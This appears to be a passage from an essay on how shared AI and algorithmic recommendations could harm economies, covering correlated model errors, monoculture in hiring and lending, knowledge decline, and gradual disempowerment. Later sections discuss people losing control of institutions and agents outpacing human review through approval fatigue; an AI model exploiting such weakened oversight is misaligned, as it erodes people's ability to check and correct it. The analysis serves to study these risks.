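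Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. The instructions clearly stated that red meant good news and green meant bad news, the reverse of the usual convention. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 did about as well as before. If four firms all used Claude 3.5, they would all get every trade backwards without copying one another, whereas only one would if each firm used a different one of the four models. All four models are now well out of date, and current ones may not make this mistake. Regulators could look for other mistakes by giving the same unusual cases to the systems that different banks use and comparing the answers.

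## Arguments about the whole economy

Regulators made banks and insurers depend on credit ratings by writing ratings into the rules. Nobody has ordered shops, factories and hospitals to follow software recommendations, but some researchers argue that a whole economy could still come to rely on them in harmful ways. Organisations might all make the same mistakes, a society might stop renewing its knowledge, or people might slowly lose control of institutions that no longer need them. How soon this could matter depends partly on how many decisions software already influences, which nobody has measured.

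### What the adoption figures leave out

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 22% in July and, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 24.2% by the second half of October. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

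Other surveys have found much higher rates of AI use. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, although only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

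Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, describes how in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking firms about using AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about using it in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to 30% by February 2026. Much of that rise presumably came from the new question.

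Even a perfect count of AI users would not measure how many decisions follow a machine's recommendation. A firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot to improve an advert, and so does a landlord whose software sets every rent. Surveys may also miss some users. A manager who accepts a program's suggested bread order every afternoon might say she doesn't use AI, because she thinks of the program as the stock system.

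Counting usage has a similar problem. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests per active business user to the company's most capable models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026. But a consultant who repeatedly disputes an answer sends more requests than one who accepts it immediately. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, but they could have spent that time on their most important decisions.

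Spending on AI is also a poor measure of how much firms rely on it for economic decisions. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which covers the payments company's own customers, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, and engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The heavy users are therefore mostly engineers, not managers who set prices or choose whom to hire. That may be changing, since in the Goldman Sachs survey the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

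A rough estimate of software's influence would need four numbers. Let u be the share of all decisions that people make in firms using AI, c the share of those for which software makes a recommendation, a the adherence rate, and d the share of accepted recommendations that differ from what the person would have decided alone. The share of decisions that the software changes is then

u × c × a × d.

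If u is 32%, c is 10%, a is 90% and d is 30%, the software changes about 0.9% of decisions. If c is 60% instead, it changes about 5%. Adoption surveys give a rough estimate of u, but no survey measures the other three across the economy.

### How a better model can make decisions worse

People usually worry that shared software will fail in unusual conditions, as the rating agencies' models did in 2008. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that shared software can also make decisions worse in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

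In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters, whose judgement is independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

In an invented example, Ana would be worth €100,000 a year to either firm, Ben €60,000 and Carl €20,000. Recruiters usually rank them correctly, but each firm's recruiters have a 10% chance of overlooking Ana's strengths and putting her last. The algorithm makes this mistake 3% of the time.

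If both firms rely on recruiters, Ana goes without a job only when both overlook her, which happens 1% of the time. If both use the algorithm, it happens 3% of the time. Carl is then hired in her place, which costs the two firms €80,000. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire, depending on what each firm uses.

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
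| This firm uses recruiters | €79,600 | €78,480 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | €81,280 | €78,800 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with €78,800 instead of the €79,600 it would have had if both had used recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second then gains from using a separate ranking, because with the shared one it can get only the runner-up. The second firm must also do better when the first firm chooses less accurately and leaves stronger candidates behind.

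The theorem does not apply to every improvement. If the algorithm in the example overlooked Ana less than 1% of the time, both firms would do better with it than with recruiters. The loss is also small here, at about 1% of the value of each hire.

### Ten lenders with one model

Sharing a model can have a much larger effect on individuals. Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly refuse a sound applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the chance is 10%.

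If 1,000 sound applicants apply to all ten lenders, they receive about 1,000 wrong refusals in total, whether the lenders make independent errors or all use the same model. If the errors are independent, nearly 350 applicants get no refusals and the rest can still borrow from at least one lender. If the lenders share a model, 900 applicants get no refusals and the other 100 are refused by all ten.

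Using slightly different models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the lenders all reach the same verdict for a share c of applicants and decide independently about the rest. The chance that a sound applicant is refused everywhere is

c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.1¹⁰.

If c is 20%, this is 2%, which is 200 million times the chance with fully independent lenders.

Independent mistakes cause harm too. If ten lenders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an applicant who can't repay, she has a 65% chance of getting a loan if she tries all ten. If they all use one model with the same error rate, her chance is 10%.

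### How similar are real models' mistakes?

Using models from different companies would help most if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

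Models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies. A bank that replaces its model with a better one might therefore make more of the same mistakes as its competitors. Some of the agreement could come from questions whose official answers are wrong, because good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites other research that traces some of the similarity between models to a common training method, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust it.

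The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the rate at which they fail together. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, ten of these are the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer to six of those ten. Kim's measure is six out of ten, or 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. That gives six out of 30, or 20%, which is a better guide to how much protection a second model offers.

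Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no invitation. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Similar decisions don't prove similar errors, however, because if every model had ranked the applicants perfectly, all 20 employers would have invited the same quarter and 75% of applicants would have received no invitation.

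The same problem affects the best evidence from real employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games and recommended whom to consider. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The average application had a 42% chance of failing, so if the results had been independent, about one applicant in 6,000 would have failed all ten times.

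Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs. The researchers partly addressed this by running every applicant through every pymetrics model, and found that each would have been recommended for at least one position. This does not show that the rejections were mistakes, because the study had no data on how well the applicants would have done the work.

Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the pattern of decisions was very close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently of one another. They conclude that shared algorithms produce a different kind of labour market. The comparison is less decisive because the earlier study used invented applicants, who probably differed less in ability than real ones. Employers with similar standards would disagree more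 about such applicants.

### Is it worse than human judgement?

Raghavan has since become less worried about the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people get jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left out whether employers use one ranking or 90. Even if employers agree on the best candidate, only one can hire her, so the others have to go further down the list.

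They extend this argument to lending, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. The argument seems weaker there, since an employer with a vacancy usually needs to fill it, but a bank that refuses a sound borrower can buy government bonds instead. If many banks do that, total lending to households and small firms may fall.

Their argument that human decisions aren't independent is stronger. Recruiters already share prejudices, such as a preference for attractive candidates and a dislike of foreign accents. Suppose the loan officers at each of the ten lenders wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants, and all ten lenders reach the same verdict on half of all applicants. About 10% of sound applicants would then be refused everywhere, the same share as with the single model. But the officers would make twice as many wrong refusals overall, so replacing them with the model would be an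 improvement.

Firms can also decide for themselves whether to use a common algorithm, which limits the damage. In the setting that Hedden and Raghavan describe, the best possible outcome is never more than twice as good as the one firms reach by pursuing their own interests. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a similar bound for hiring markets and concludes that algorithmic monoculture seems "to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. With a limit of two, half the possible value could still be lost in the worst case, but the usual loss should be much smaller.

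Another remedy is to combine many independent assessments into one shared ranking. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, the combined ranking produced better hires than separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared algorithm produced the worst. But someone would have to keep making the separate assessments, and an employer that bought the software to avoid that work may not want to pay for them.

Hedden and Raghavan are most convinced by the objection that shared algorithms can hinder learning. If lenders begin offering loans to a new kind of business and the first few borrowers happen to default, a single model used by everyone may stop recommending such loans, and lenders would then never find out that the early defaults were bad luck. With ten separate models, one will probably have better early results and continue recommending the loans. Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for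 people who always choose what currently looks best and can all choose the same option.

They add that a shared system can still learn if some people don't follow its recommendations. Overrides therefore have a value that the studies of individual firms leave out. A loan officer who overrides the model may lose her bank money on average and still provide the only evidence that the model is wrong about a group of borrowers, unless the bank already approves a few applicants the model rejects, chosen at random.

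### Could a society forget what it knows?

AccComp's accountants relearned their work because consultants, colleagues and course teachers still understood it. *AI, human cognition and knowledge collapse*, a 2026 working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, considers what happens if shared knowledge also declines.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises their model. People who work something out for themselves learn what to do in their own situation and add a little to what everyone knows. An accountant who solves an unusual tax problem helps her client, and may then explain the solution to a colleague or post it online. An AI system that acts on her behalf can give her the solution without adding to what everyone knows. She has no reason to consider this loss to other people when she decides how much effort to make.

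A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how this could become self-reinforcing. Suppose that there are 100 units of shared knowledge, that 10% becomes outdated each year and that people's efforts replace exactly that much. If AI reduces their contribution from 10 units a year to 7 and it remains at 7, the stock gradually falls to 70 units and stays there. But suppose that people find their efforts less useful when they have less shared knowledge to build on, so that they always contribute 7% of whatever remains. The stock then shrinks by 3% a year, halves in about 23 years and keeps falling.

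In the full model, a more accurate AI can therefore improve decisions today and leave people worse off later. This depends on how much people reduce their effort when good advice is available, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured this. Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed little sign of a large reduction in effort, but they did only a single task, and a person might respond very differently after five years.

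The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge. In business, I expect this assumption to fail before the others, because software can run experiments.

A program could plan tests like Zalando's and publish the results. As evidence of decline, the critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The fall fits the theory, but some of the missing posts may have been routine questions whose answers were already public.

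*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* concludes that collapse is not inevitable and recommends better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. An accounting association could do this by paying members to write up difficult cases, which would reward the part of their work that benefits everyone else.

### Who trains the next experts?

Some knowledge isn't written down, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn this way. Nobody can verify how much an expert has taught a beginner, so the two can't write a reliable contract for the teaching. The most knowledgeable experts run production and each teach several beginners, which spreads the best methods and makes the economy grow.

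Software that does entry-level work raises output as soon as firms adopt it. But it can reduce later growth by moving beginners away from the best teachers, even if just as many beginners have jobs. Suppose a leading accountant with a skill level of 100 trains ten beginners, who each reach 90% of her level. Her firm then automates most of their work and keeps only four. The other six find jobs with an average accountant, whose skill level is 60, and reach 90% of that, or 54. All ten still have jobs, but their average skill is about 68 instead of 90.

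Ide also finds that technology can have the opposite effect if it lets more beginners learn from the best experts. A leading accountant who spends less time checking arithmetic might have time to teach 15 people. The pessimistic result therefore depends on where the beginners end up working, which statistics on entry-level jobs alone would not show.

It also depends on tacit knowledge staying in people's heads. If software can learn an expert's methods from her decisions and explain them well, beginners may need her less. The results for inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy study are only somewhat encouraging, because those doctors were still examining patients themselves. Beginners whose tasks have been automated may not get that practice.

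### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broadest argument. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Companies have had to take account of people because they needed workers and customers, and governments have had to because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of what humans do, these institutions will have less need to serve people.

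Competition can lead firms to give up human judgement. A bank might pay loan officers to hear from applicants its software has refused. If the officers find too few good loans to cover their salaries, a rival without them can charge less and take the bank's customers. The bank's managers then have a sound business reason to dismiss the officers, even though some applicants would lose their only chance to correct a mistake.

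Going back to human review becomes harder each year. The officers who did it find other work, nobody trains replacements, and customers get used to an answer within seconds. The first bank to restore human review would bear the whole cost while its competitors kept their lower prices.

How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that defer to software start with 10% of a market, and their sales grow 10% a year relative to everyone else's. After 30 years they have about 66%. If their advantage is only 1% a year, they have about 13%. In Yotzov's survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers concern AI in general, not the removal of human review, but they give little sign that competition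 is already forcing most firms to defer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and a related one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption needs defending, because AI companies depend on investors, electricity, computer chips and enforceable contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough, progress in AI might stop. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument doesn't require any single great advance. Banks could replace most of their loan officers with existing software, so slower progress might delay the process without preventing it.

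People also keep their legal powers. Shareholders can replace a company's managers, and voters can demand laws such as California's rule on dismissals. This is a serious objection, since software cannot vote, however large its market share. The strength of this objection depends on whether people can still tell what has gone wrong and are able to change it. After 2008, governments had the authority and a strong reason to reduce reliance on credit ratings, but still found it difficult.

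All of this is speculative for now, and the early stages of disempowerment would look much like ordinary, useful automation. Researchers could better distinguish the two by measuring how long banks, hospitals and public offices can keep working without their software, and whether that time is getting shorter.

### Would competition and liability correct the problem?

A lender that disagrees with the model all the others use can't easily make money by lending to the sound applicants they have refused, because those applicants are mixed in with people who were rightly refused.

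Suppose that 1,000 sound and 500 unsound applicants apply for loans, and the common model is wrong about 10% of each group. It refuses 100 sound applicants and 450 unsound ones. If a new lender judged these refused applicants by an independent method that is wrong 20% of the time, it would approve 80 of the sound ones and 90 of the unsound ones, so more than half of its borrowers would fail to repay. Even if its method were as accurate as the common model, a third would fail to repay. Lending to applicants the common model refuses is profitable only if the lender is much better at judging them, perhaps because it knows a trade or a town well.

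Competition also works differently when AI systems make the choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language models chose carriers. Their choices on the first day were extremely similar, but whether this lasted depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded. When a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, the next customer has a reason to choose another. However, the paper also cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people learned to differ.

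Competition does even less to preserve shared knowledge. A firm that trains beginners well may lose them to a rival, and one that publishes its solutions helps its competitors. Shared knowledge can therefore shrink even when each firm acts sensibly, so the remedies involve paying people to share or teach.

Liability can help by making firms pay for mistakes that harm applicants, tenants or patients. A bank that had to compensate people for wrongful refusals would have more reason to keep the loan officers who catch such mistakes. But liability can also encourage conformity. If a court asks whether a lender acted reasonably, using the same well-known model as other lenders is a safer defence than trusting one officer's judgement. The law would better protect useful dissent if courts asked whether the lender had tested the model on its own applicants.

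### When software acts without waiting

All three arguments become stronger if software carries out decisions instead of recommending them. An AI agent can search for suppliers, compare prices, place an order and pay for it. A person may never accept or reject a recommendation, in which case there is no adherence rate to measure. RealPage's automatic acceptance already worked this way for rent changes within set limits, but an agent can take a much wider range of actions.

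Agents are still uncommon in small businesses. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of small businesses using AI used agents and 86% used chatbots, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). About three-quarters of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

Most agents can ask for approval before an important step, but this may not give people much control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop reading what they approve. An agent also produces more material than anyone can review. If it proposes 200 actions in an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer needs 100 minutes to check an hour's work.

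Checking only the final result is quicker but misses mistakes along the way. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 61%. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that careless approvals could end up in the training data for later agents, which would then learn to repeat actions that nobody had properly examined.

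Their paper is a position paper that draws on evidence from many kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly people who supervise agents lose the ability to supervise them. Its proposed remedies include pausing before consequential actions, rotating reviewers before they get tired, and regularly practising the underlying work. These would take time, and most firms buy agents to save time.

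The timing of an override also matters more with agents. A manager who rejects a recommended order of 2,400 loaves loses nothing, but one who discovers that an agent has placed the order only after the bakery delivers it has to pay for the bread. If several hundred shops use agents based on the same model, they may all place the same mistaken order before any manager sees it. When the software only gave advice, some of those managers would have disagreed with it and stopped the order.

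A firm can reduce this risk by letting an agent spend small sums freely and requiring approval for anything larger or harder to reverse. Someone still has to choose those limits, which will be hard for a manager who has only watched an agent make small, routine purchases.
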